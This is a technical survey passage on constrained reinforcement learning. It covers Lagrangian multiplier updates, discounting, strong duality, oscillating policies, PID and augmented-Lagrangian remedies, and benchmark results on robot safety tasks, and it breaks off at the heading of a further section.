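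Episode totals need neither discounting nor long-run averages. The expected total from any step is the cost of that step plus the expected total from the next, the usual recursion with γ = 1. But both the expected total and the best policy depend on how many steps remain. In *e-COP* (2024), Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues therefore use a separate policy for each step of a fixed-length episode and update these policies from the last step to the first. They prove that the difference between two policies' totals is an undiscounted sum of advantages, one for each step.

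e-COP penalises the same cost that it limits, so Assumption 4 reduces to Assumption 2. Agnihotri and colleagues also add a quadratic term that takes effect before the policy reaches the limit. They prove that the penalised problem at each update has the same solutions as the constrained one if the penalty weights are large enough. Like the exact-penalty results, this result assumes exact solutions, but the practical algorithm takes gradient steps and uses the previous policy's state frequencies in place of the new one's, so it can still stop at an infeasible local minimum.

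### Separate discount factors and Feinberg's hardness result

It might be simpler to keep γ = 0.99 for the reward and give the cost its own discount factor, closer to 1. Some code already has a separate setting for the cost discount factor. *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (2024) sets it to 0.9 for one of its Lagrangian baselines.

When reward and cost have different discount factors, they no longer combine into r − λc under a single discount. If the reward uses 0.99 and the cost uses 0.999, a unit of cost counts 92 times as much relative to reward at step 500 as at step 0. The best policy may need to avoid cost more strongly as the run goes on, which a policy that depends only on the current state cannot do.

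Feinberg and Shwartz proved in *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* (1995) that if this problem has a feasible policy, it has an optimal policy that eventually follows a fixed, deterministic rule. Before then, the policy may vary by step and may randomise, but randomising needs at most as many extra actions as there are constraints. Their *Constrained dynamic programming with two discount factors* (1999) gives an algorithm that computes an optimal policy for one objective and one constraint with different discount factors.

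Feinberg's *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (2000) proves that the problem gets much harder with many discount factors when policies must be stationary, meaning that they depend only on the current state. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* states the result as follows. Checking whether a feasible policy exists is NP-hard in a problem with m states and 2m − 1 constraints with distinct discount factors. If all the constraints share one discount factor, the problem is a linear program.

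The proof uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a route through a directed graph can visit every vertex exactly once and return to the start. The vertices become states, the edges become actions, and the agent earns 1 each time it leaves the starting vertex. On a graph with N vertices, a Hamiltonian cycle brings the agent back every N steps, so its discounted reward is

1 + γᴺ + γ²ᴺ + … = 1/(1 − γᴺ)

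A deterministic policy earns exactly this amount only if it follows a Hamiltonian cycle. A randomised policy can earn the same amount at one discount factor without following such a cycle. With N = 3 and γ = 0.5, an agent that returns after two steps with probability 1/3 and after four steps with probability 2/3 earns the same as one that always returns after three steps. At γ = 0.9 it earns less, so the two can be distinguished by using a second discount factor.

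Feinberg and Shwartz gave an algorithm for the case of one reward and one limited cost, and the result does not show that this case is hard. Their algorithm needs a known model and a policy that can depend on time. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* lists as an open question whether gradient training with updates at two speeds can work with several discount factors.

### The chance of reaching an unsafe state

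Suppose the cost is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. A run that enters an unsafe state by step T has a discounted cost of at least γᵀ, so

probability of an unsafe state by step T ≤ J_Cγ / γᵀ

With γ = 0.99 and a discounted cost of 0.01, the probability is at most 2.7% by step 100 and 20% by step 300. After step 458, the bound exceeds 100% and no longer limits the probability.

Many limits are weaker still, because the constraint function is negative in safe states. Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang (2022) analyse this common choice in *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. If the function is −1 in safe states and 9 in unsafe ones, its average is zero for a policy that spends 10% of its discounted time in unsafe states, so the policy satisfies a limit of zero.

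Tabas and colleagues remedy this by replacing the constraint function in the penalty with an indicator (1 in unsafe states, 0 elsewhere) minus a tolerance δ. The constraint then caps the discounted share of time in unsafe states at δ. They call this a near-term chance constraint because discounting gives early steps more weight. At γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps carry about 63% of the weight.

This cap limits the discounted share of time spent in unsafe states, not the share of runs that fail. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, a policy can meet the cap even if the first step of every run is unsafe, because that step carries exactly 1% of the weight. Limiting the share of runs that fail requires a cost that counts each failed run once, without discounting.

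Tabas and colleagues also show how to limit severity. If the average discounted excess over a threshold of 2 is at most 0.05, the worst 10% of discounted time has an average cost of at most 2 + 0.05/0.1 = 2.5.

A limit on the worst episodes can conflict with training on the average cost even without discounting. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy that costs 0 in 90% of episodes and 100 in the rest. Its average cost is 10, but its worst 10% of episodes average 100. A policy that costs 20 in every episode would satisfy a limit of 25 on the worst 10%, while the first policy would not. But a penalty on the average cost favours the first policy, and more strongly as λ grows.

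One of the methods Tetteh and Fleming tested has this mismatch. It updates λ from the worst 10% of the ten latest episodes (a single episode), while its critic predicts the average cost. On a navigation task, it did not bring the worst episodes within the budget. A version whose critic predicted the upper tail of the cost also failed, so the mismatch was probably not the only cause of the failure.

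### Limits in every state

Discounting does not change a limit that applies separately at every step, because both sides are multiplied by the same γᵏ. *Reinforcement Learning of Markov Decision Processes with Peak Constraints* (2019) uses this fact. Its Lagrangian has a separate multiplier for each step, so the penalty at step 500 can be as heavy as the one at step 0. A single λ cannot do this without also raising the penalty on early costs.

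Other methods use a separate multiplier for each state. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one in which a neural network outputs λ(s). As in RCPO, the critic learns fastest and the multiplier network slowest, and the convergence theorem guarantees only a locally optimal policy. If a state cannot be made safe, the dual update raises λ(s) there indefinitely. Because the network uses the same parameters for every state, this can affect the multipliers of nearby states that are safe.

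*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) limits the discounted cost from each point in a run onwards, for every history that the policy can produce. In the example with γ = 0.9, "later" has a discounted cost of 0.231 at step 0 but 1.9 at step 20. A threshold of 1.5 in every state therefore rules out "later", and also rules out choosing it half the time, which the original limit on the expected total allows. But a steady cost of 0.14 per step would pass, since its discounted sum never exceeds 1.4, even though it totals 140 over 1,000 steps.

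## Theory: whether the multiplier and the policy settle

Training can end on a policy that breaks the limit even if the cost has no infeasible local minimum and the penalty uses the same cost as the limit. In the two-armed problem, for example, arm A has reward 1 and cost 1, arm B has reward 0 and cost 0, and the expected cost may be at most 0.3. The only local minimum of the cost is "always B", which is feasible. But the dual update can keep the policy switching between A and B throughout training, so the final policy depends on when training stops.

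The multiplier gets within a few hundredths of its optimal value, so it is not the source of the problem. That optimal value determines the best achievable reward but not which policy achieves it.

### Occupancy measures and strong duality

A constrained problem has strong duality if its dual, which fixes λ before choosing the policy, has the same optimal value. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved this in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* for CMDPs with bounded rewards in which some policy is strictly below the limit (Slater's condition).

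The result is not obvious, because expected reward and expected cost are neither concave nor convex in the action probabilities. The proof replaces these probabilities with the policy's occupancy measure, the discounted share of time that the agent spends taking action a in state s:

ω(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Both expected values are linear in ω. For example, J_R is the sum of ω(s, a) r(s, a) over all states and actions, divided by 1 − γ. Dividing ω(s, a) by the sum of ω over all actions in state s gives the probability that the policy chooses a in s.

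The average of two occupancy measures is always the occupancy measure of some policy, but usually not of the policy that averages the two probability tables. In the earlier two-step problem, two a's cost 0.4, a mixed pair costs 1 and two b's cost nothing. If the agent can see its first action when it chooses its second, the two kinds of averaging give different policies. Averaging the tables for "always a" and "always b" gives an agent that flips a coin at both steps. Half of its pairs are mixed, and its expected cost is 0.6. Averaging the occupancy measures gives an agent that flips a coin once and then repeats its first action. Its expected cost is 0.2, halfway between the original policies' costs of 0.4 and 0.

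So if one limit allows a reward of R₁ and another allows R₂, the limit halfway between them allows at least the average of R₁ and R₂. The best reward is therefore a concave function of the limit. Concavity and Slater's condition together give strong duality, and λ* is the slope of this function at the actual limit. In the two-armed problem, raising the limit by 0.01 raises the best reward by 0.01, so λ* = 1.

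An agent that cannot see its first action cannot repeat a random first choice, so the argument fails for it. With a limit of 0.1, its best feasible reward is about 0.003, but its dual problem has a value of 0.25, reached at λ = 2.5. The best feasible reward of an agent that does see its first action is also 0.25.

For flexible policy classes, Paternain and colleagues bound the gap. Suppose that for every policy, the network can produce one whose action probabilities differ from it by at most ε in total in each state. The dual value then falls short of the best unrestricted reward by at most

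(B_R + λ_ε B_C) × ε/(1 − γ)

Here B_R and B_C bound the reward and cost of a single step, and λ_ε is the optimal multiplier for a slightly tighter limit. If all three are 1 and γ = 0.99, a gap below 1 requires ε below 0.005. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that most policy networks do not meet this condition, because they output only the mean of the action distribution and sometimes its variance. For instance, a single bell curve cannot represent a policy that makes a robot swerve either sharply left or sharply right.

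They also analyse dual descent, which repeatedly trains a policy at the current λ and then updates λ from the policy's cost. They prove that this brings the dual value close to the optimum if training always comes within some fixed δ of the best penalised reward, whatever λ is. At "always a", the infeasible local minimum of the two-step problem, the policy falls short of the best penalised reward by 0.4λ − 1 once λ exceeds 2.5. This shortfall grows with λ, so no fixed δ covers it. Even when the assumption holds, the theorem does not bound the policy's cost.

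### What the optimal multiplier leaves open

In the two-armed problem, every p has a penalised reward of zero when λ = 1. The best feasible policy, p = 0.3, therefore maximises it, but so does "always A". Szepesvári's two-state counterexample from the first section has the same structure.

Occupancy measures show why this is common. In a finite CMDP, they form a polytope whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. The constraint limit cuts through the polytope, and the best feasible policy often lies on the cut, partway along an edge. The penalised reward is linear in the occupancy measure, so if it reaches its maximum partway along an edge, it is constant along that edge. The deterministic policies at both ends then have the same penalised reward as the best feasible policy.

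*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who chooses uniformly at random, every strategy breaks even on average, but only the uniform strategy gives the opponent no reason to change. Similarly, the right policy must both maximise the penalised reward and keep the dual update from changing λ*. When λ* is above zero, this second condition requires the cost to equal α exactly. Training at a fixed λ* enforces only the first condition. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, use the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that such training is enough.

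The 2019 paper on strong duality described the constrained problem and its dual as equivalent. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), by the same four researchers, gives a counterexample to the practical reading of that claim. An agent has to monitor two regions, R₁ and R₂. It must spend at least a third of its time in each and as much of the rest as possible in a third place, R₀. From R₀ it can move to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to R₀. The best policy chooses between its two options with equal probability everywhere, so the agent spends a third of its time in each place.

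With one multiplier for each region, no choice of the two weights singles out this policy:

| Multipliers | What maximises the weighted reward |
|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Returning to R₀ at every opportunity, for half of the time |
| λ₁ above 1 and above λ₂ | Staying in R₁ forever |
| λ₂ above 1 and above λ₁ | Staying in R₂ forever |
| Both equal to 1 | Any policy at all |

Each of the first three rows breaks at least one requirement. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that, in the last row, finding the right policy among the maximisers is as hard as solving the original problem. If only one policy maximises the penalised reward at λ*, that policy is the constrained optimum. But whenever the constrained problem requires randomness, several policies tie for the maximum.

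### A policy that keeps switching

Suppose training fully solves the two-armed problem at each λ before updating λ with η = 0.1. When λ is below 1, the policy always picks A, so its cost is 1 and λ rises by 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. When λ is above 1, the policy always picks B, so its cost is 0 and λ falls by 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03.

Starting from zero, λ passes 1 after 15 updates and reaches 1.05. If the policy picks B when λ is exactly 1, the process then repeats every ten updates:

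| λ | 1.05 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | B | B | A | B | B | B | A | B | B | A |

Three of the ten policies have a cost of 1, which is 0.7 over the limit, and the other seven earn no reward. The average cost over the cycle is exactly the limit of 0.3, but no policy in the cycle has that cost. If training stops at an arbitrary update, the final policy breaks the limit about 30% of the time.

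Smaller steps do not make the policy settle. With η = 0.01, λ stays within 0.01 of its optimal value, but the policies still alternate between A and B in the same proportions. If η shrinks to zero, λ converges to 1, but the policy still does not converge. The earlier argument that the constraint is satisfied if λ settles therefore works only if the policy settles too.

Real training changes the policy gradually, so the policy oscillates smoothly instead of jumping. If p is the trained parameter, the gradient of the Lagrangian with respect to p is 1 − λ. The policy moves towards A while λ is below 1, and λ rises while p is above 0.3. When p falls to 0.3, λ is still above 1, so p keeps falling. With a step size of 0.1 for both, p and λ circle the solution about once every 63 updates and never get closer to it.

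### Mixture policies

Most guarantees for such methods concern the mixture policy, which picks one of the policies seen in training at random and follows it. A short calculation shows why the mixture satisfies the limit when its members do not. Each update raises λ by at least η times the current excess, J_C − α, counting an excess below the limit as negative. Adding up T updates from λ = 0 gives

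average excess ≤ λ_T / (ηT)

If λ stays bounded, the right-hand side shrinks to zero. In the example, λ is 1.00 after 1,000 updates and the bound is 0.01. The actual excess is also 0.01, because the first 15 policies all chose A.

The bound does not protect against an infeasible local minimum. When the two-step agent is stuck at "always a", λ keeps growing but the bound stays at about 0.3, because every policy in the mixture violates the limit by that much.

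In the two-armed problem, drawing a new policy from the mixture for every episode gives the same behaviour as p = 0.3. If the user instead draws once and installs that policy permanently, there is a 30% chance that it picks A forever. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that the method also has to store every policy from training, which takes a lot of memory when each one is a large network.

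In principle, a single policy with the average occupancy measure can replace the mixture. This policy is easy to compute for a small table. For a network, averaging the parameters does not average the occupancy measures. Even averaging tables failed in the two-step problem, where it gave a cost of 0.6 instead of 0.2. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider finding a compact description of the average policy a difficult problem in itself.

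### Running the dual update after training

Their own remedy lets the switching continue in deployment. It treats λ as part of the state, so the policy network receives both the observation and the current multiplier. During training, the network sees many sampled values of λ and learns to maximise the penalised reward for each, without dual updates. In deployment, λ starts at zero and the agent updates it from the costs it incurs. In the two-armed problem, the network would learn to pick A when λ is below 1 and B when it is above 1, so the deployed agent would go through the cycle in the table.

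The multiplier then records past violations. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that almost every run satisfies the limit on average over the long run, with an average reward within ηB²/2 of the best, where B bounds how far the constrained quantity can be from its limit at any step. The proof assumes Slater's condition and a network that maximises the penalised reward at every λ, so it doesn't cover a network stuck in a local optimum.

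In a test with four regions that required 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the agent's time, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met every requirement. Ordinary primal-dual training, which updates the policy by gradient steps instead, can produce similar averages if it never stops, but it reacts slowly. On the three-place problem, the policy took about 8,000 runs to change after λ₁ rose above 1, because the agent had to relearn what to do. λ₁ kept rising during that delay, which made the next swing larger.

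This solution suits requirements that average out over time, such as energy use or monitoring. It suits a limit on crashes less well, since the agent may exceed the limit for long periods after staying below it earlier. It also requires the agent to measure its costs after deployment.

### Entropy regularisation

Another approach is to add the bonus for random behaviour mentioned earlier, so that each λ has only one best policy. The bonus is τ times the entropy of the action probabilities, −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s). In the two-armed problem the best policy then becomes

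p = 1 / (1 + exp((λ − 1)/τ))

With τ = 0.1, p no longer jumps from 1 to 0 as λ passes 1:

| λ | 0.9 | 1 | 1.085 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.73 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 |

The dual update stops only where p = 0.3, at λ = 1 + 0.1 × log(7/3) ≈ 1.085. Near this point, raising λ by 0.01 lowers p by about 0.021. With η = 0.1, each update therefore removes about 21% of λ's remaining distance to 1.085, and ten updates remove about 90%.

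A smaller τ makes the curve steeper and requires a smaller step. With τ = 0.01, the slope is ten times as large, and an update with η = 0.1 overshoots by more than the original error, so the oscillation returns. To prevent this, η has to be below about 0.095.

The bonus generally lowers the reward, though not in this example, where the limit alone determines p. An arm C with cost 1 and reward 0 is never worth choosing. If we add one, the regularised policy with τ = 1 still has a cost of exactly 0.3, but it picks C 8% of the time and earns 0.22 instead of 0.3. With τ = 0.1, it picks C about once in 70,000 choices. In a discounted problem, the bonus lowers the reward by at most τ log|A|/(1 − γ), where |A| is the number of actions, because no policy can earn a larger bonus. With four actions, γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.01, this bound is about 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 100.

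With a limit of zero, λ never stops rising, because no finite penalty brings an entropy-regularised policy's cost to zero. No policy can have a cost below zero, so Slater's condition fails and the convergence theorems do not apply.

### Guarantees for the last policy

A last-iterate guarantee covers the single policy that training ends with. In 2023, Ding and colleagues described their guarantee as the first with an explicit convergence rate for methods that update the policy and λ together using the same constant step size. One of their two algorithms adds an entropy bonus for the policy and a quadratic term that pulls λ towards zero. It needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ updates, ignoring logarithmic factors, to bring both the shortfall in reward and the excess cost below ε.

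The other algorithm is "optimistic". Each update first takes a trial step to predict where the policy and λ are heading, then takes the real step using the gradients at the predicted point. This damps the rotation around the solution without a bonus, so it adds no bias. The distance to the solution shrinks by a constant factor per update, but that factor depends on the problem and can be very close to 1. The proof also requires coverage.

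The algorithm of Lu and colleagues also uses the entropy bonus and the pull on λ. For a cost limit it works as follows:

1. Form the penalised reward r − λc at the current λ and compute the action values Q, including the entropy bonus.
2. Make one natural policy gradient update. With the recommended step size, the new probability of each action is proportional to exp(Q/τ).
3. Measure the cost of the new policy and set λ to (1 − βμ)λ + β(J_C − α), kept between zero and a cap. Here β is the step size and μ is the strength of the pull.
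4. After the last round, hold λ fixed, train a fresh policy with it for a few more updates and deploy that policy.

Earlier methods of this type solved the penalised problem almost exactly before each change to λ. Lu and colleagues show that a single policy update between changes to λ is enough if β is small. The best policy for the penalised problem then changes little when λ changes, and each update moves the current policy part of the way towards it.

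The rates below count policy updates and ignore logarithms:

| Method | Updates for an error of ε | Increase for a tenfold smaller error |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, regularised | 1/ε⁶ | 1,000,000 times |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy update per change to λ | 1/ε⁵ | 100,000 times |
| The same, after a warm start | 1/ε³·⁵ | about 3,200 times |
| Lu and colleagues, penalised problem solved almost exactly each time | 1/ε² | 100 times |

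The warm start trains the policy close to its optimum for the initial λ, which takes few updates. Making K policy updates per change to λ, instead of one, lowers the exponent from 3.5 to 2 + 3/2ᴷ, which is 2.75 for K = 2. Lu and colleagues describe 1/ε³·⁵ as the fastest known last-iterate rate for primal-dual methods that do not assume coverage.

Most earlier last-iterate results assumed coverage, and dropping this assumption is the main theoretical advance. However, the 1/ε⁶ result may not have needed it. Lu and colleagues list that result as requiring coverage, but Ding and colleagues state that their regularised method works without an exploratory start, and the corollary assumes only Slater's condition.

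The natural gradient also depends on coverage, because it needs accurate action values even in states that the agent rarely visits. The theorems require the error in these values to be small for every state and action. The version for log-linear policies estimates action values at a fixed set of state-action pairs, at most 5,050 for 100 features. In practice, this requires a simulator that can start runs from any of those pairs, much like the random restarts discussed earlier.

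The two larger experiments do not test the claim either, since both start from a uniform distribution over all states. On their grids of 21 and 25 states, the algorithm converged faster than five earlier methods and without oscillating. Another test used the two-armed problem itself, with the limit written as a 70% minimum for arm B. A standard primal-dual method kept oscillating, while the new algorithm converged.

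The pull on λ leaves a small violation. When λ stops changing, step 3 gives J_C − α = μλ, so with μ = 0.01, as in that test, p settles near 0.31 instead of 0.3. The user can correct this by training with a slightly tighter limit. Ding and colleagues prove that, with a suitable margin, the last policy has no violation.

The guarantees still require a strictly feasible policy and a known lower bound on its margin, and that bound sets the cap on λ. They cover tabular and log-linear policies. For log-linear policies, the features must represent the action values with an error of order ε⁴, so halving ε requires reducing that error by a factor of 16. Lu and colleagues leave neural networks to future work. With a neural network, the problem can have infeasible local minima, and neither an entropy bonus nor a better schedule for λ removes them in general.

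### Damping the multiplier

Practical code often changes the rule for λ and leaves the objective alone. The ordinary dual update is integral control, and it overshoots because λ keeps rising until the cost is back at the limit. Stooke and colleagues add two terms from the PID controller, a standard device in engineering whose initials stand for proportional, integral and derivative:

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D)

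Here Δ is the current excess J_C − α, I is the running total of Δ with a floor at zero, and D is the increase in cost since the previous update, or zero if the cost fell. K_P, K_I and K_D are constants the user chooses. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary dual update.

Suppose the limit is 25, the cost was 20 at the last update, K_I = 0.01 and the other two constants are 0.05:

| Cost | Δ | I | D | λ, integral term only | λ, all three terms |
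|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 0.10 | 1.35 |
| 50 | 25 | 35 | 15 | 0.35 | 2.35 |
| 30 | 5 | 40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 20 | −5 | 35 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

With only the integral term, the penalty is largest when the cost has almost returned to the limit, and it barely falls once the cost is below the limit. The full rule raises the penalty while the cost is rising and lowers it as soon as the violation ends.

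Stooke and colleagues explain the effect by treating training as an oscillator, like a weight on a spring. For small steps, the curvature of the Lagrangian provides the damping that makes the oscillation die out. In the two-armed problem, reward and cost are both linear in p, so there is no curvature and p swings indefinitely. The proportional term adds damping in the direction in which the cost changes. With K_P = 1, K_I = 0.1 and a policy step of 0.1, the swings halve about every 14 updates and p settles at 0.3.

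This works because the policy changes gradually and can stop partway. If training fully solved the penalised problem at every λ, it would produce only "always A" or "always B", no matter how λ was set.

The integral term is still necessary because, with only the proportional term, p can rest only where λ = 1, which requires an excess of 1/K_P. The quadratic penalty left the same permanent violation in the earlier section on penalties. The right constants also depend on the scale of the reward. If all rewards are ten times as large, λ* is too, and K_P, K_I and K_D have to grow by the same factor. Stooke and colleagues reduce this dependence by rescaling the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient.

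An augmented Lagrangian adds the missing curvature to the objective itself. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* combines the multiplier with a quadratic penalty of weight ρ. Written for a cost limit, the objective is

J_R − (ρ/2) × max(0, J_C − α + λ/ρ)² + λ²/(2ρ)

In the two-armed problem, the objective with the quadratic term has its maximum at p = 0.3 + (1 − λ)/ρ, as long as this lies between 0 and 1. Each λ therefore has one best policy, and at λ = 1 that policy is the constrained optimum. After training each policy, the method raises λ by ρ/2 times the excess, p − 0.3. With ρ = 10 and a start at λ = 0, the first three policies have p = 0.4, 0.35 and 0.325, and the excess halves with each update. Unlike an entropy bonus, the quadratic term does not shift the final policy away from the constrained optimum.

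For complete tables, the penalised problem is concave in the occupancy measure, so the curvature also helps beyond this example. The proof requires a solver that approaches the global maximum over the rounds. With coverage, a form of policy gradient can do this in about 1/ε⁶ total updates.

For a policy that follows gradients, the augmented Lagrangian is closely related to the PID rule. Its gradient is that of the penalised reward r − λ′c with

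λ′ = max(0, λ + ρ(J_C − α))

This is an integral term plus a proportional term with K_P = ρ. Stooke and colleagues say a drawback of the quadratic penalty is that it adds a second curvature term, which can reduce the damping. But their λ contains the proportional term, so the same curvature enters their equations too.

Both methods change only the size of the multiplier that the policy gradient uses, so neither moves an agent out of an infeasible local minimum such as "always a".

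## Benchmark tests: the average cost of the final policy

Most benchmark studies train an algorithm several times under a cost limit and report the average cost of the final policies. An average above the limit may mean that training stopped at an infeasible local minimum, but a slow or oscillating multiplier can have the same result. Most published averages above a positive limit exceed it only slightly. In the most thorough study of Lagrangian methods, the largest excess relative to the limit probably comes from a multiplier that rose too slowly.

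### Six robots and a torque limit

In the 2018 torque experiment by Tessler and colleagues, RCPO was within the 25% limit on three of the six robots after a million training steps and slightly above it on the other three. The table gives the final torque in per cent for RCPO and three fixed penalties.

| Robot | No penalty | λ = 0.00001 | λ = 100 | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4 | 37.4 | 2.4 | 24.0 |
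| Walker2d | 24.6 | 28.4 | 17.8 | 25.2 |
| Hopper | 31.5 | 31.4 | 14.3 | 26.0 |
| Humanoid | 28.6 | 28.1 | 30.5 | 24.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8 | 40.8 | 13.9 | 26.7 |
| Ant | 36.7 | 35.9 | 16.7 | 15.2 |

A penalty of 0.00001 is too small to change training, so the gap between the first two columns gives a rough idea of the noise. The gap is 7 points for Swimmer, 3.8 for Walker2d and 3 for HalfCheetah. RCPO exceeded the limit by 0.2 points on Walker2d and 1.7 on HalfCheetah, both within that noise. It also exceeded the limit by 1 point on Hopper, and that difference might be real, since the first two columns differ by only 0.1 there.

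The multiplier λ may also have grown too slowly. It started at zero with a learning rate of 0.0000005. The published pseudocode updates λ once per run, and a HalfCheetah run lasts 1,000 steps, so λ would still be below 0.0004 after a million steps even if the robot used full torque throughout. A penalty that small should have no visible effect, yet RCPO cut HalfCheetah's torque from 37.8% to 26.7%. The code probably updated λ more often, or measured torque on a larger scale, than the paper suggests. For the Mars rover, Tessler and colleagues started λ at 0.6 to save time.

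Humanoid used more torque with λ fixed at 100 than with no penalty, although a heavier penalty should reduce torque. Its reward also fell, from 617 to 119. One possible reason is that a run ends when the robot falls. At λ = 100, a torque of 30% subtracts 30 from the reward at each step, far more than the robot gains, so it may lose less by falling early than by walking gently. That would be the same mismatch as in the earlier example of a gait that ends in a fall. Tessler and colleagues do not report how long the runs lasted, so the robot may instead have failed to learn. The torque limit was attainable, since RCPO reached 24.3% on the same robot.

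The λ = 100 column is also relevant to the paper's defence of Assumption 4, which relies on gradient descent being able to reach the zero-torque policy from anywhere. Only Swimmer came close to zero torque. The other five robots ended between 13.9% and 30.5%, although the penalty far outweighed the reward. This does not prove that they were in other local minima, because the reported figures include random noise that the policy adds to each motor's torque. The average stays above zero until training shrinks that noise, which may take more than a million steps.

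On Walker2d, the unpenalised robot already met the torque limit, using 24.6% torque and earning a reward of 3,364. RCPO earned only 592, 82% less, and still finished just above the limit at 25.2%. A fixed λ of 0.1 used less torque than RCPO (13.6%) and earned more reward (824). RCPO therefore ended far from the best feasible policy, which the proof allows.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019) repeated the rover test on a smaller grid, with a limit of 0.2 on the discounted probability of hitting a rock. They ran each method 25 times and tuned the learning rate of λ over powers of ten. Their method, which returns a mixture policy, met the limit and matched RCPO's reward after about 8,000 steps. They describe the two methods as performing similarly on this constraint. Because the grid is small, the test provides little evidence about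 large networks.

### Three ways to set the multiplier

Spoor and colleagues provide much better evidence. The March 2026 version of their study covers 2,480 training runs of 35 million steps each, on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used collection of simulated safety tasks. In four tasks, a small robot must avoid hazards while it circles, reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box. In the other four, a robot runs as fast as it can under a speed limit, and the cost is the number of steps on which it exceeds the limit.

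They trained 2,000 of the runs with 25 fixed values of λ and picked the best value for each task and limit. They compared that value with the plain dual update and with a PID rule. Each combination had ten runs with different random seeds. The table shows the average cost over the last 5% of training, with an asterisk where it is above the limit.

| Task | Limit | Tuned fixed λ | Plain dual update | PID |
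|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle | 10 | 3.91 | 9.61 | 4.10 |
| PointCircle | 25 | 4.75 | 19.94 | 23.37 |
| PointGoal | 10 | 8.49 | 9.06 | 27.47* |
| PointGoal | 25 | 25.48* | 25.52* | 30.84* |
| PointButton | 10 | 11.39* | 7.78 | 15.56* |
| PointButton | 25 | 14.11 | 26.73* | 24.85 |
| PointPush | 10 | 11.88* | 8.88 | 10.68* |
| PointPush | 25 | 28.05* | 25.35* | 20.36 |
| Hopper | 25 | 6.31 | 24.54 | 26.56* |
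| Hopper | 400 | 428.91* | 357.75 | 347.49 |
| Walker2d | 25 | 2.96 | 22.64 | 29.82* |
| Walker2d | 400 | 410.22* | 381.70 | 417.78* |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 4.82 | 22.26 | 16.76 |
| HalfCheetah | 400 | 283.79 | 315.36 | 386.97 |
| Ant | 25 | 0.52 | 27.75* | 18.60 |
| Ant | 400 | 506.27* | 323.48 | 376.74 |

The tuned fixed λ and the PID rule each exceeded the limit in 7 of the 16 cases. The plain update exceeded it in 4, by at most 2.75, or 11%.

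Some of its misses could be due to chance. On PointPush, the ten runs had a standard deviation of 2.37, so the excess of 0.35 is less than half a standard error. On PointGoal, the standard deviation was only 0.56, which makes the excess of 0.52 about three standard errors. An infeasible local minimum is an unlikely cause, because the method reached an average cost of 9.06 on this task when the limit was 10.

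A rise during training in the λ needed to hold the cost down would explain the PointGoal result better. The needed value may rise as the robot gets better at its task, and the plain update raises λ only while the cost is above the limit. Spoor and colleagues used a step size of 0.035 and about 1,750 updates of λ. If the code follows the published rule exactly, an average excess of 0.52 over the last 88 updates raised λ by about 1.6. The multiplier had therefore not settled, so the argument that a settled multiplier implies a satisfied limit does not apply yet.

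The PID rule ended with an average cost of 27.47 on PointGoal, where the limit was 10. The standard deviation across its ten runs was 2.13, too small for chance to explain the excess. The other two methods met the limit with the same kind of network, so the limit was attainable. The likely cause is the choice of gains, with K_P and K_I at 0.0001 and K_D at zero. With these gains, an excess of 17.47 adds about 0.0017 to λ per update, or 3.1 over the whole run, while the plain rule would add 3.1 in five updates. The proportional term also contributes only 0.0017, so it provides almost no damping. The comparison is in effect between two step sizes, one 350 times the other, and is weak evidence about PID control in general. Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only this configuration, which they describe as the most common one in practice.

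With a fixed λ, the final policy's average cost was above the limit in some cases and below it in others. On the four speed tasks with the lower limit of 25, average costs were between 0.52 and 6.31, and the Ant robot's average reward was negative. Spoor and colleagues attribute some of these deviations to the smoothed curves they used to choose λ.

At the limit of 400, costs also varied widely between runs with a fixed λ. On HalfCheetah, the average cost was 284 and the standard deviation was 428. This is close to the largest spread possible for ten costs between 0 and 1,000 with that average, so most runs must have ended near 0 or near 1,000. Theory predicts this if very different policies have nearly the same penalised reward at λ*. The plain update reduced the standard deviation to 191 and the PID rule reduced it to 62. Both rules also gave a smaller spread than the fixed λ on the other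 three robots. Feedback from the measured cost seems to select between policies that have nearly the same penalised reward under a fixed λ.

Individual runs can exceed the limit even when the average is below it. On Hopper, the plain update averaged 24.54 with a standard deviation of 6.23. If the costs are normally distributed, about 47% of runs would end above 25. Spoor and colleagues ask whether users should train with a stricter limit for this reason. That depends on how much reward they would lose. On PointGoal, lowering the limit from 25 to 10 reduced the plain update's reward from 22.8 to 6.6, while on PointCircle it made almost no difference. They recommend testing each task at several limits, such as 15 and 40 for PointGoal, because a method that does well at one limit may do badly at another.

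### Comparisons of more algorithms

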